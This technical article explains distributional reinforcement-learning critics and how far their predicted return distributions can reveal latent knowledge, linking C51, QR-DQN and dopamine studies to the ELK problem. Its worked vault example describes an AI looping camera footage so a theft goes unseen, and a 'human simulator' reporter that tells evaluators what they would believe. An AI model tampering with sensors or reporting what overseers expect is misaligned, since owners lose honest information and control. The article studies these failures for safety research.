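# Distributional critics and latent knowledge: what a predicted distribution of returns reveals about the world and what it leaves out

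## Return distributions, critics and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Reinforcement learning trains a system to make a series of decisions by rewarding it for how they turn out. Many such systems contain a critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come. An ordinary critic predicts only the average, while a distributional critic predicts the probability of each possible total. Researchers mostly want this extra detail because it seems to help agents learn and lets them take account of risk. It also bears on a problem in AI safety called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to find out what a trained system has learned about the world when the people responsible for it can't check for themselves. If a critic predicts that a plan will bring a high reward nine times in ten and nothing the tenth time, that looks like a clue to what happens the tenth time, which an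 average would hide.

### States, rewards and returns

The system that acts is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment produces a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The rule by which the agent chooses actions is its policy. The policy may choose actions at random, and the same action in the same state may lead to different rewards and next states. The environment's transition kernel specifies the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The sequence of states, actions and rewards in one run is a trajectory.

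The simplest models assume that the agent sees the full state. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this case with the more general one, where the agent gets only a partial or noisy observation and has to keep its own running summary of what is going on. A picture of a door, for instance, could match many places in a building. ELK starts from the same gap between the world and an observation of it, since a camera provides only observations, and someone can tamper with it.

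The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying each one by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In Murphy's example, where γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 adds 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so an agent that maximises its return has a reason to reach the reward sooner. Discounting also keeps the return finite when a run never ends, as long as the rewards are bounded.

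Suppose a delivery robot starts in a lobby and its policy is to make for the mailroom. It earns 10 on arrival and nothing before that, and γ is 0.9. On half of its trips the corridor door is open, the rewards are 0 and then 10, and the return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. On the other half the door is shut and the robot loses a step going round, so the rewards are 0, 0 and 10, and the return is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The value of the lobby, as a starting state s, is the expected return:

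V(s) = E[G | s] = 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 8.1 = 8.55

A scalar critic outputs this number and nothing else. No trip ever returns 8.55. The return distribution keeps the two sorts of trip apart:

P(G = 9 | s) = 0.5 and P(G = 8.1 | s) = 0.5

The two returns that have nonzero probability here are the atoms of the distribution. The mean can be calculated from the distribution, but not the reverse. A lobby where the robot always collected 8.55 immediately would have the same value, but its distribution would have a single atom. The same is true of critics that take an action as input along with the state, as they often do. Bista (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that two actions can have the same expected return and very different return distributions. Both the value and the distribution also depend on the policy and the reward function. If the robot started to dawdle, or the reward at the mailroom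 changed to 20, both would change even though the building stayed the same.

The idea of studying the full distribution of returns is nearly as old as the mathematics of expected returns. Work on it dates from the 1970s and 1980s, but for a long time it served special purposes such as managing risk. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, argued that it deserved a central place. They built a distributional critic into an agent for Atari video games and got what were then the best results on several of them. Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland (2023), in the textbook *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the theory around random returns instead of expected values. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023) mentions that a risk-conscious user can get the variance of the return, and the probability that it falls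 below some threshold, from a distribution but not from a mean. For the robot, the probability of a return below 8.5 is one half.

According to the 2017 paper, the return distribution describes randomness in the agent's interactions with its environment, not anyone's uncertainty about what the environment is like. The 0.5 in the example is how often the door is shut. If the door were always open but the robot had too little experience to tell, the true return distribution would have one atom, at 9.

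### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the ELK problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group. Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that an AI system operates to protect a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot follow what all the actuators are doing.

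A learned model takes the camera's footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge whether the outcome in the predicted footage is good. A second model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure looks for an action sequence that this model scores highly.

Some sequences score well because they stop the thief, but others do so by replacing the diamond with a fake or interfering with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the real one is gone. The search does not favour the sequences that protect the diamond, since the footage looks equally good in each case. Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible, but they do not want to rely on it. A sufficiently sophisticated plan may defeat any given set of sensors, and they consider it unstable to need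 ever more sensors to guard the diamond against the vault's own operating system.

Their alternative starts from the predictor's ability to forecast what a hacked camera will show. For that forecast to be accurate, some part of the predictor's internal calculation must reflect the hacking. In that sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering, even though its output is a video of a diamond on a pedestal. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge, but they list signs of it. The question should concern something concrete in the world, some feature of the system's computation should reliably correlate with the true answer, and the system should do better at its training task because of that correlation. Latent knowledge is information that a trained system uses or encodes but does not report.

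In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) clarify that "latent" facts are hidden from whoever is asking the questions, and may or may not be hidden from the AI system. A fact can be hidden from someone who has the relevant data but cannot interpret it. In one of their examples, a drone streams its camera picture and laser range measurements to a human operator. The operator cannot interpret the laser readings, but the drone's software may infer from them how large and how far away an object is.

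### Two kinds of reporter

To find out what the predictor knows, Christiano and colleagues imagine attaching a reporter to it, a second output that shares the predictor's internal calculation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Trainers can supply correct answers only for cases that people understand, such as footage from a vault controlled by a much weaker system whose attempts to tamper are obvious. The hope is that a reporter that learns to answer these questions will also answer honestly in cases people don't understand.

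It might not, because two different reporters would pass the same training. Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, a web of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. The human's net has one for where the diamond is, with values like "in the vault" and "in the robber's pack". One reporter, the direct translator, reads the predictor's variables, finds the position that contains the diamond, and converts it into the human's terms. The other, the human simulator, uses only the footage and the list of actions to work out what a person who had seen them would conclude.

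The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a write-up of a contest held in early 2022, illustrtypes of answers with two worlds that produce identical camera footage. In the first, the diamond is safe, and in the second, a thief has taken it but the hacked camera shows it in place. When asked whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, the human simulator answers yes in both worlds, while the direct translator answers yes in the first and no in the second.

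On the training cases, where people can tell what happened, the two reporters give the same answers and so earn the same score. If the people labelling those cases make even occasional mistakes, the human simulator scores better, because it copies the mistakes. The trainers therefore need another way to make training favour the translator, and the obvious methods have flaws. One is to penalise complexity, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But that dictionary gets longer as the predictor's picture of the world gets larger and stranger, while the model of the human stays the same size, so the penalty could end up favouring the simulator. Another method, suggested by several of the contest's 197 entries, is to reward reporters whose answers differ between worlds with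 identical footage. The Alignment Research Center replied that a bad reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a story consistent with the footage, so its answers would vary without being honest.

Friedl and colleagues have since proved part of this worry correct. They show that no training strategy that relies on feedback and looks only at an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The agent may instead learn to give the answers that its evaluators would mark as true. Such training may still often work. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) extends the same contrast from vaults to language models, whose internal features may track the truth while training fits their outputs to whatever an evaluator can currently observe. Christiano and colleagues had already suspected that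 a solution would need information from beyond a reporter's behaviour. One possible source is a critic's predictions, which a system makes in order to act and which are not trained to satisfy a human questioner.

### From a predictor to a critic

Christiano and colleagues gave the SmartVault an explicit predictor of observations because they considered this the cleanest case. They say in footnotes that a more realistic system might also learn a value function, to which ELK would matter too, and that the problem carries over almost word for word to reinforcement learning agents without such a predictor.

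The problem may carry over to critics, but their outputs are different. A predictor of footage outputs a picture of the room for every moment of the night, so anything that leaves a visible trace affects how well it does in training. A critic predicts reward totals, and two nights can differ in every frame and end with the same total. A distributional critic gives more information about the totals than a scalar critic does, but it still predicts only totals.

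In a simplified version of the vault, the agent has a critic but no predictor of footage. It receives 1 if the camera shows the diamond in place until morning and 0 if the camera shows that the diamond has gone. The return for the night is this reward minus any expenses, with no discounting. At nightfall the agent chooses one of four plans.

| Plan | What happens | Return distribution | Mean return | Probability that the diamond is safe |
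|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD | A guard watches the diamond. One night in ten a thief gets past and the camera shows the theft. | 1 with probability 0.9; 0 with probability 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| SEALED BOX | The agent locks the diamond in a secure display box, which costs 0.1. | 0.9 always | 0.9 | 1 |
| FAULTY LOOP | The agent plays old footage through the camera feed while a thief takes the diamond. One night in ten the playback fails and the empty pedestal shows. | 1 with probability 0.9; 0 with probability 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
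| PERFECT LOOP | The agent plays old footage while a thief takes the diamond, and the playback never fails. | 1 always | 1 | 0 |

An error-free scalar critic would output the column of means, and an agent that chose by those means would pick PERFECT LOOP. An error-free distributional critic would output the column of return distributions. Neither critic would output the last column, which is the one the owner wants.

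How much of that last column the owner could recover by studying the critic depends on how much of the critic the owner can examine. With a single prediction, for one plan on one night, the owner can learn only what can be inferred from a return distribution about the events that produced it. An owner who could query the critic in every state might combine the answers to work out how the vault behaves, including its playback equipment, if the whole critic contains enough information for that. The internal activations of the critic's neural network may also hold information that doesn't appear in any predicted return. The owner would then need to know whether the network represents what has happened to the diamond and, if it does, whether a reporter could read it out.

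## How a distributional critic is trained and what its output means

The critics in the vault example made no errors, but a real critic is a neural network whose predictions start out roughly arbitrary and move towards a series of targets during training. With some kinds of target, the network learns the distribution of returns, while with others its output looks like a return distribution but means something else. Anyone interpreting the output therefore needs to know what the critic was trained to match.

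### The distributional Bellman equation

One way to get a target is to wait until the run is over and add up the discounted rewards, which is called the Monte Carlo method. The alternative, called bootstrapping, is to take one step, note the reward, and let the critic's own prediction for the next state stand in for everything still to come. Bootstrapping rests on the Bellman equation, which for expected returns is

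Q(s, a) = E[R + γQ(S′, A′)]

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, R is the immediate reward, S′ is the next state and A′ is the action the policy chooses there. The distributional version replaces the average Q with the random return itself, Z:

Z(s, a) =ᴰ R + γZ(S′, A′)

The small D means that the two sides have the same probability distribution, though they may differ on any single run. Bellemare and colleagues point out that the right-hand side has three sources of randomness: the reward, the next state and action, and the return that follows from there. For a fixed policy, only one set of return distributions satisfies the equation, and repeated updates approach it.

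Suppose the delivery robot now starts in a loading bay and takes a lift to the lobby. The ride gives a reward of R = −1. Four times in five, the robot reaches the lobby, where its return is 9 or 8.1 with equal probability. One time in five, the lift jams and the run ends with no further reward. The update below uses γ = 0.9.

| What happens | Probability | Return from the next state | After discounting (× 0.9) | After adding the reward (−1) |
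|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby, door open | 0.4 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Lobby, door shut | 0.4 | 8.1 | 7.29 | 6.29 |
| Lift jams | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Discounting shrinks the returns towards zero, the reward shifts them all by the same amount, and the probabilities of the next states mix them into one distribution. The last column and the probabilities beside it give the new prediction for the loading bay. Its mean is 5.156, the same value the ordinary Bellman equation gives (−1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 8.55).

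A learning agent isn't given the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. It observes one transition per trip, such as a ride that reaches the lobby, and the target for that trip contains only 7.1 and 6.29. Training mixes the targets for the two outcomes in the right proportions over many trips, because rides reach the lobby four times as often as they jam.

### Learning probabilities for fixed returns

The exact update soon becomes unmanageable because each further step back can multiply the number of possible returns, while a network has a fixed number of outputs. Bellemare and colleagues therefore fixed the possible returns in advance. Their Atari agent, C51, is named for its 51 fixed returns, called atoms, which are spaced 0.4 apart from −10 to 10. The researchers chose these limits after preliminary experiments on five of the games. For each action, the network outputs a probability for each atom,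 and the 51 probabilities sum to 1.

Shrinking and shifting nearly always moves the returns off this grid, so C51 projects each target back onto it. It splits the probability of each return between the two nearest atoms according to how close they are, and assigns any return beyond the grid to the atom at that end. The return of 7.1 lies three quarters of the way from 6.8 to 7.2, so three quarters of its probability goes to 7.2 and one quarter to 6.8. The distribution for the loading bay becomes 0.10 on each of −1.2 and −0.8, 0.11 on 6.0, 0.29 on 6.4, 0.10 on 6.8 and 0.30 on 7.2. The mean is still 5.156, but the three possible returns have become six, none of which the robot ever receives.

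Training then works as it does for an image classifier, except that the classes are returns instead of kinds of object. The loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ mᵢ log pᵢ, where mᵢ is the target's probability for atom i and pᵢ is the network's. Averaged over many trips, this loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the average of the targets, so training mixes the targets from single trips in proportion to how often they occur.

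The spacing of the atoms limits what the critic can represent. Suppose that a plan for the vault returns 1.0 on half of all nights and 0.95 on the other half, because on those nights the agent spends 0.05 on something. Both returns fall between the atoms at 0.8 and 1.2. A plan that always returned 1.0 would put a probability of 0.5 on each atom, and one that always returned 0.95 would put 0.625 on the lower atom and 0.375 on the upper. The alternating plan puts 0.5625 on the lower and 0.4375 on the upper, the same as a plan that returned 0.975 every night. The projection preserves the average return but loses the fact that there were two different returns. Even distinguishing a constant 0.95 from a constant 1.0 requires the network to predict a probability to within about 0.1.

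This results from the designer's choice of range. If the grid ran from 0 to 1, the same 51 atoms would be 0.02 apart and the two returns would be easy to separate. With only two atoms, the histogram would carry no more information than the mean.

The blurring also builds up. The calculation for the loading bay used the exact returns from the lobby, but a C51 critic would already have spread those returns over four atoms, and would spread them again when computing the prediction for the bay. Bellemare and colleagues were surprised that C51's predictions for Atari games were often broad and close to bell curves, although the games were deterministic. They attributed this to the repeated projection. A wide predicted distribution is therefore weak evidence of randomness in the world.

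*Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Rowland, Wenliang and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a fixed policy, repeated projected updates converge to a single approximation of the true return distributions, which can be made as close as desired with a fine enough grid of atoms. It also proves that when a learner can sample transitions at will from every state, estimating the whole distribution takes essentially no more samples than estimating the mean.

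### Learning returns for fixed probabilities

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) reversed this scheme. Its agent, QR-DQN, gives each of its N atoms the same probability, 1/N, and learns where to put them. Each atom estimates a quantile, the return that a given fraction of outcomes falls at or below. With five atoms, the fractions are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. For the loading bay, the correct positions are −1, 6.29, 6.29, 7.1 and 7.1, which happen to reproduce the distribution exactly.

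The method for finding these positions is quantile regression. In its simplest form, the learner draws a return from the target distribution and adjusts each atom θ by

θ ← θ + α(τ − 1[target < θ])

where α is a small step size, τ is the atom's fraction, and the bracketed term is 1 if the target is below θ and 0 otherwise. The atom for τ = 0.9 moves up by 0.9α whenever the target is at or above it and down by 0.1α whenever the target is below. For returns that vary smoothly, these movements balance when nine targets in ten fall below the atom. There is no grid to project onto and no range to choose.

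Dabney and colleagues checked that this recovers real return distributions. They ran a fixed policy 1,000 times in a small maze of two windy rooms, where one move in ten went in a random direction, to measure the returns directly. A critic with 32 atoms then learned from 10,000 runs of the same policy, and its prediction for the starting square converged towards the measured distribution.

QR-DQN has limited resolution in probability, while C51 has limited resolution in the size of returns. With four atoms instead of five, QR-DQN's prediction for the loading bay would be −1, 6.29, 7.1 and 7.1, so the probability of a jam would appear to be 0.25. With two atoms, the prediction would be 6.29 and 7.1, which leaves out the jam. Dabney and colleagues used 200 atoms in their Atari experiments. The lowest atom estimates the 0.0025 quantile of the return, so a disaster that struck one night in 500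 would not affect the correct position of any atom, however bad it was, whereas C51 could give it a probability of 0.002.

To make training smoother, the version of QR-DQN that scored best squares errors smaller than 1 instead of taking their absolute size. When all the returns in a problem lie within 1 of each other, as the GUARD plan's returns of 0 and 1 do, the atoms settle on expectiles, which are lopsided averages, instead of quantiles. The atom for τ = 0.05 should be at 0, since a thief gets past the guard one night in ten, but it would settle at about 0.32, a return that never occurs.

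### Why finite summaries cannot be updated exactly

In general, a critic that predicts 51 probabilities or 200 quantiles won't get those numbers right, however much data it trains on. Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, using a property they call Bellman closedness. A statistic here is any number that summarises a distribution. A set of statistics is Bellman closed if a rule that holds in every environment gives their values for a state and action from the reward, the discount factor and the values of the same statistics at the next states. The mean is closed, with the Bellman equation for Q as the rule, and so are the mean and variance together.

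The median return of an action cannot be computed from only the transition probabilities and the median returns of the states it leads to. Suppose an action leads to state A with probability 0.6 and to state B with probability 0.4, with no reward on the way and no discounting, and B always returns 0. If A always returns 5, the action's median return is 5. If A returns 5 only 60% of the time and 0 otherwise, A's median is still 5, but the action returns 5 on just 36% of runs, so its median is 0. A critic that stored only medians would have 5 for A and 0 for B in both cases, so no rule could compute the action's median correctly in both.

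Rowland and colleagues proved that among finite sets of statistics that are averages of some function of the return, the only closed ones are equivalent to the first few moments (the averages of the return, its square, its cube and so on). The statistics that C51 and QR-DQN learn are not closed. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that without discounting, averages of certain exponential functions of the return are also closed. In *Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024), Cho, Han and colleagues extended the analysis to statistics that are not averages, and found that adding other statistics to quantiles cannot make them closed. The highest and lowest possible returns are closed, but a learner cannot estimate them without bias from sampled transitions. Moments are closed and a learner can estimate them without bias, but the first few leave the shape of a distribution largely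 undetermined.

The resulting errors arise even with unlimited data, when the critic is a table and the agent sees the full state. Rowland and colleagues showed that the average error shrinks as the number of statistics grows, but the guarantee can be loose. For a C51-style critic whose grid covers every possible return, the bound is γ/(2(1 − γ)(K − 1)), where K is the number of atoms. With 51 atoms, the bound is 0.09 when γ = 0.9 and 0.99 when γ = 0.99. The second bound guarantees almost nothing, because the statistics lie between 0 and 1. These are worst-case bounds, and the learned distributions are often accurate in practice.

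The errors can make the predicted distribution too wide or too narrow. Rowland and colleagues tested several methods on a chain of states that ended in a reward with two likely values. The C51-style critic matched the true distributions well but overstated their variance. A critic that learned expectiles and treated them as possible returns soon collapsed to a single value. Rowland and colleagues fixed this by constructing a full distribution consistent with the stored expectiles at each update. *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the lack of closedness as a limitation of quantile methods. It describes the extra step as computationally demanding and notes that some researchers avoid that step by learning quantiles alongside the expectiles or by working with sets of sample returns.

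### Histograms that are not return distributions

A C51-style histogram is meant to approximate the distribution of returns. Some other critics output a histogram because designers often find cross-entropy easier to train with than squared error, even when they only want the mean. You can tell the two kinds apart by their training targets. If the target already averages over events that have not happened yet, the critic can't learn the spread in returns that those events cause.

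The loading bay shows what each kind of target would lead to, ignoring projection and other errors.

| Training target | What the critic learns for the loading bay |
|---|---|
| The return observed on each trip | −1 (probability 0.2), 6.29 (0.4), 7.1 (0.4) |
| Reward plus the discounted distribution at the next state | −1 (0.2), 6.29 (0.4), 7.1 (0.4) |
| Reward plus the discounted mean at the next state | −1 (0.2), 6.695 (0.8) |
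| Reward plus the discounted mean, smoothed with a bell curve | Humps around −1 and 6.695, with a width set by the designer |

When the target uses the mean at the next state, the learned distribution still shows the jammed lift, because the lift jams during the step that the agent observes. The corridor door comes one step later, so its possible outcomes are averaged into a single number. The smoothed version corresponds to HL-Gauss, which turns a single target number into a bell-shaped histogram before applying cross-entropy. Its output looks more like a return distribution than the pair of spikes does, but the added width comes from a training setting and is unrelated to the door.

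DreamerV3, an agent that trains largely on runs imagined by its own model of the world, is an intermediate case. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, changed how the model learns but kept DreamerV3's critic as it was. That critic outputs a distribution, and they describe it as predicting the distribution of λ-returns. Leaving out a factor that marks the end of a run, the λ-return at step t is

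Gₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)v(sₜ₊₁) + λGₜ₊₁]

where v is the critic's estimate of the mean return and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Each step blends some of that average into the target. In the loading bay, the gap of 0.81 between the returns with the door open and with the door shut shrinks to 0.81λ. For a chance event n steps after the current one, the effect on the target is λⁿ times its true size, so with λ = 0.95 an event 20 steps away shows up at 36% of its real effect. When an imagined run reaches its last step, the mean replaces everything beyond. The critic may predict the distribution of λ-returns perfectly and still understate the spread of actual returns, especially the part that comes from distant events.

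### Distributional critics in current robots and language models

The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses a critic that passes this test. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot model that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. Its critic takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a probability for each of 201 bins of return. It is trained with a cross-entropy loss to predict the bin that contains the return observed on each recorded attempt.

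The reward is −1 for every step until the robot succeeds, with a large penalty at the end if it fails. For a successful attempt, the return is minus the number of steps remaining. The histogram therefore forecasts how long the task will take, with the probability of failure at the low end. The critic scales the values to lie between −1 and 0 according to the maximum length of the task. If the bins divide that range evenly, each covers about two and a half seconds of a task that may last 500 seconds. The training method uses only the mean of the histogram, to judge whether an action did better than expected, but the rest of the histogram can also be examined.

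Swerdlow, Dong and Finn (2026), in *Generative Value Classifier*, present a less clear case from October 2026. Most critics estimate how likely each return is, given an action. Theirs estimates how likely the action is, given each return, and reverses the relationship with Bayes' rule:

p(z | s, a) ∝ p(a | s, z) p(z | s)

where z is a return. They train both factors on full bootstrapped distributions, projected onto a grid in the manner of C51, so no average over the future has entered the target. But they also smooth the target with a bell curve, and the likelihoods are approximations on an unknown scale. To compensate, they raise the two factors to powers chosen by tuning, typically 40 for the action likelihood and 0.1 for the return probability. With exact likelihoods, both powers would be 1. A separate squared-error term keeps the mean close to its target. When they removed that term,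 success fell below 10% on all three tasks they tried. The mean of the output therefore has direct support from training and its shape has much less. In one set of experiments, on four simulated robot-arm tasks, the whole distribution had only five bins; in the others it had between 11 and 51.

In language models, the "state" is the text so far and an action adds the next token, a word or part of one. *DFPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a distributional critic for training such models. The critic turns random noise into a set of sample returns for each token, and Zhu and colleagues found that it made training more stable when the rewards were noisy. But the samples do not follow the plain distribution of returns, because one part of the loss pulls them towards the critic's current estimate of the mean and other parts control the tails. Zhu and colleagues report that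 the lower tail contracts slightly and the upper tail expands, as intended. Rare bad outcomes lie in the lower tail, so anyone who takes the samples at face value could think those outcomes milder than they are.

Many language models may have no critic to examine. Zhu and colleagues compare DFPO with two standard training methods, PPO and GRPO. Of these two, only PPO trains a critic. GRPO generates a group of answers to the same question and scores each answer against the group's average reward. Leading developers rarely publish enough about their training to show how common critics now are. Even when a developer uses PPO, the critic is usually scalar, and the finished model can run without it.

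### One policy and one reward function

A critic's predictions hold only for one policy and one reward function, because return distributions depend on both. That policy can be a mixture of different behaviours. The data for π∗0.6 combine human demonstrations, attempts by successive versions of the robot's policy, and attempts in which an expert took over partway to correct a mistake. Amin and colleagues fit the critic to all the data collected so far and refit it after each round, so a high predicted chance of success may partly reflect how often a person stepped in.

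C51 and QR-DQN have a different problem, because their policy depends on the critic. When they build a target, they assume the agent will next take the action with the highest predicted mean, so the policy changes as the predictions do. Bellemare and colleagues showed that the means still converge under idealised updates but the distributions may not. In their example, one action always returns 0 and another returns 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both have a mean of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer either, and under some tie-breaking rules the predicted distribution for the preceding state switches back and forth forever. Something similar could happen in the vault if PERFECT LOOP were unavailable. The other three plans all have a mean of 0.9, so a tiny change in the estimates could switch the prediction at nightfall from a guaranteed 0.9 to a gamble between 1 and 0, even though nothing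 about the building had changed.

When the policy changes, an old critic may still be right about the old policy but wrong about the new one. A bootstrapping critic is easier to update because it can learn from stored transitions, using the new policy to choose the next action in each target. A critic that learns from observed returns needs new runs, or at least old ones that resemble what the new policy would do.

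A change in the reward function is occasionally easy to handle. Doubling every reward doubles every return, so the old predictions need only rescaling. But if the reward at the mailroom rises from 10 to 20 while the lift's reward stays at −1, the loading bay's best return goes from 7.1 to 15.2. Calculating the new return requires knowing that 7.1 was the sum of −1 and a discounted reward of 8.1, and the critic's output contains only the total. Likewise, if the vault's owner begins to penalise tampering, the critic's predictions will not reflect the penalty until the critic has trained on rewards that include it.

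## What one return distribution reveals about outcomes and hidden facts

Suppose a critic has learned from the returns of actual runs and predicts a return distribution close to the true one. A single prediction can show things that an average would hide, such as whether a run can turn out in very different ways, and how likely and how bad the worst returns are. A reader with some background knowledge may also be able to work out what the agent believes about something it cannot see.

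### Peaks and tails

When a run can end in a few very different ways, the return distribution often has a separate peak for each. DeepMind (2020) illustrated this with a computer-controlled figure trying to jump over a gap. The figure either falls in or lands on the far side, and its predicted return distribution has two peaks.

C51 learned predictions of this kind for Space Invaders, a game in which the player shoots at descending rows of aliens. Bellemare and colleagues show its predictions at a moment when three of the available actions would fire the laser too early and eventually lose the game. For each of these actions, the critic gives a substantial probability to a return of 0, the value when the game ends, separate from the higher returns that follow if the agent survives. The safe actions have similar distributions, with a slight advantage for moving left, which follows the aliens.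 Someone who saw only these distributions could tell which actions risked ending the game, but not that the danger came from a badly timed shot, which Bellemare and colleagues knew from watching the screen.

In the vault, GUARD and SEALED BOX both have a mean return of 0.9, but GUARD returns either 1 or 0, while SEALED BOX always returns 0.9. An owner who knows how the rewards work can conclude that the camera will show a theft one night in ten under GUARD and never under SEALED BOX.

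The mean is even less informative about rare disasters. Suppose another plan returned 1 on 999 nights out of 1,000 and −100 on the remaining night, when a faulty heater burned down the building. Its mean return would be 0.899, almost the same as for SEALED BOX. An accurate return distribution would assign −100 a probability of 0.001.

A real critic might not show that atom, because the return could lie beyond the end of a C51 grid or be too rare for QR-DQN's quantiles. The atom would also be missing if the critic trained only on nights without a fire, and there is a 37% chance of that with 1,000 independent nights.

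The conditional value at risk (CVaR), a common summary of the low tail, is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 0.1, the CVaR is 0.9 for SEALED BOX and 0 for GUARD. With α = 0.2, GUARD's CVaR rises to 0.5, because thefts make up only half of the worst fifth of its nights.

The planner in *RS-Diffuser* (Gong, 2026) uses CVaR to choose between courses of action. A generative model gradually refines random noise into a sequence of future states. At each stage, a critic trained on observed returns predicts quantiles of the return for that sequence, and the planner adjusts the sequence to raise the CVaR. Switching from the lower tail to the upper one makes the same trained system risk-seeking instead of risk-averse. Gong tested the planner on simulated robots that received random penalties and on navigation tasks with risky regions. It achieved a higher average return,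 a higher average over the worst tenth of episodes, and fewer safety violations than earlier methods.

The low tail therefore contains usable information about danger if the danger lowers the reward. In the vault, a planner that maximised CVaR would choose PERFECT LOOP, because even its worst return is 1.

### Decoding rewards from dopamine neurons

The designer of a distributional critic knows which return or quantile each output stands for. Neuroscientists have reconstructed reward distributions from the activity of brain cells without knowing in advance what each cell stood for.

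Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. In the standard theory, they all compare the reward with the same expectation, the mean. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) proposed that some neurons use a higher expectation and others a lower one, so that together they represent a whole distribution. If so, a middling reward should make the neurons with higher expectations fire less and those with lower expectations fire more.

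Dabney and colleagues tested this on existing recordings from mice. In one task, six mice received one of seven amounts of water, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, chosen at random. For each of 40 dopamine neurons, the researchers estimated the reversal point, the amount at which the reward began to raise the neuron's firing instead of lowering it. Some neurons reversed between the two smallest rewards and others between the two largest. The same 5-microlitre reward significantly raised the firing of 13 neurons and lowered that of 10. Noise could not explain the differences, because reversal points estimated from half of the data predicted those estimated from the other half (a correlation of 0.58).

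To get from reversal points to a distribution, they relied on the theory's explanation of why the neurons differ. A neuron that responds more steeply to pleasant surprises than to unpleasant ones should settle on a higher expectation. If the two slopes are α⁺ and α⁻, and τ = α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻), the neuron's expectation V should be an expectile of the reward R, the value at which

τ E[max(R − V, 0)] = (1 − τ) E[max(V − R, 0)]

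When τ = 0.5, a neuron's expectation, which is its reversal point, is the mean reward. Three neurons with τ equal to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 all have a reversal point of 0.5 if the reward is always 0.5. If the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, their reversal points are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The spread of the reversal points therefore depends on the spread of the rewards, and a computer can search for the reward distribution that best fits the slopes and reversal points of all the neurons.

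Dabney and colleagues recovered a distribution with several peaks, like the true distribution of rewards. The same procedure failed to recover that shape from a simulation of the standard theory. They also analysed a task in which three odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Of 31 dopamine neurons, 10 had a significantly optimistic response to the 50% odour and 9 a significantly pessimistic one. The distributions that best fitted the neurons' responses came close to the true probability for each odour.

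In the task with seven amounts, the researchers decoded the distribution from responses to the water, which came too late for the mouse to use the information. In *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) looked for the distribution in responses to an odour that came before the water, and tried to decode the reward's timing as well as its size. Sousa's doctoral thesis, *Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes the experiment in detail. Four odours always led to 4.5 microlitres of water, after 0, 1.5, 3 or 6 seconds. A fifth led to an amount drawn from a two-peaked distribution with the same mean, after 3 seconds. The team recorded 43 identified dopamine neurons in six mice and used 450 milliseconds of their activity shortly after the odour began.

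A single discounted value cannot separate size from delay. With a discount factor of 0.5 per second, a reward of 2 in one second's time is worth the same as a reward of 1 now. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 1.8, so someone who knew both values could tell the two cases apart. Sousa found that the neurons did differ in how steeply they discounted. If neuron j has discount factor γⱼ, its response to an odour that signals a reward of fixed size should, after scaling, be

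Dⱼ ≈ Σₜ γⱼᵗ p(t)

where p(t) is the probability that the reward arrives after a delay of t. Sousa estimated each γⱼ and then solved the equations for p(t), and the results reflected the different delays for the four odours. The discount factors came from responses to those same odours, so delays that had played no part in the fitting would have been a stricter test. But the mice's behaviour offers some independent support. On trials when they began licking earlier, the decoded time of the reward was earlier too.

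Differences in discounting had also obscured information about size. After Sousa corrected for them, responses to the fifth odour gave nearly the same distribution of amounts as responses to the water.

For each odour, Sousa then multiplied the distribution of amounts by the distribution of times to get a two-dimensional map of future reward. This worked in this experiment because each odour had only one delay. If an odour had meant either a small reward soon or a large one later, multiplying would have lost the link between size and time, and the map would have included large rewards arriving soon.

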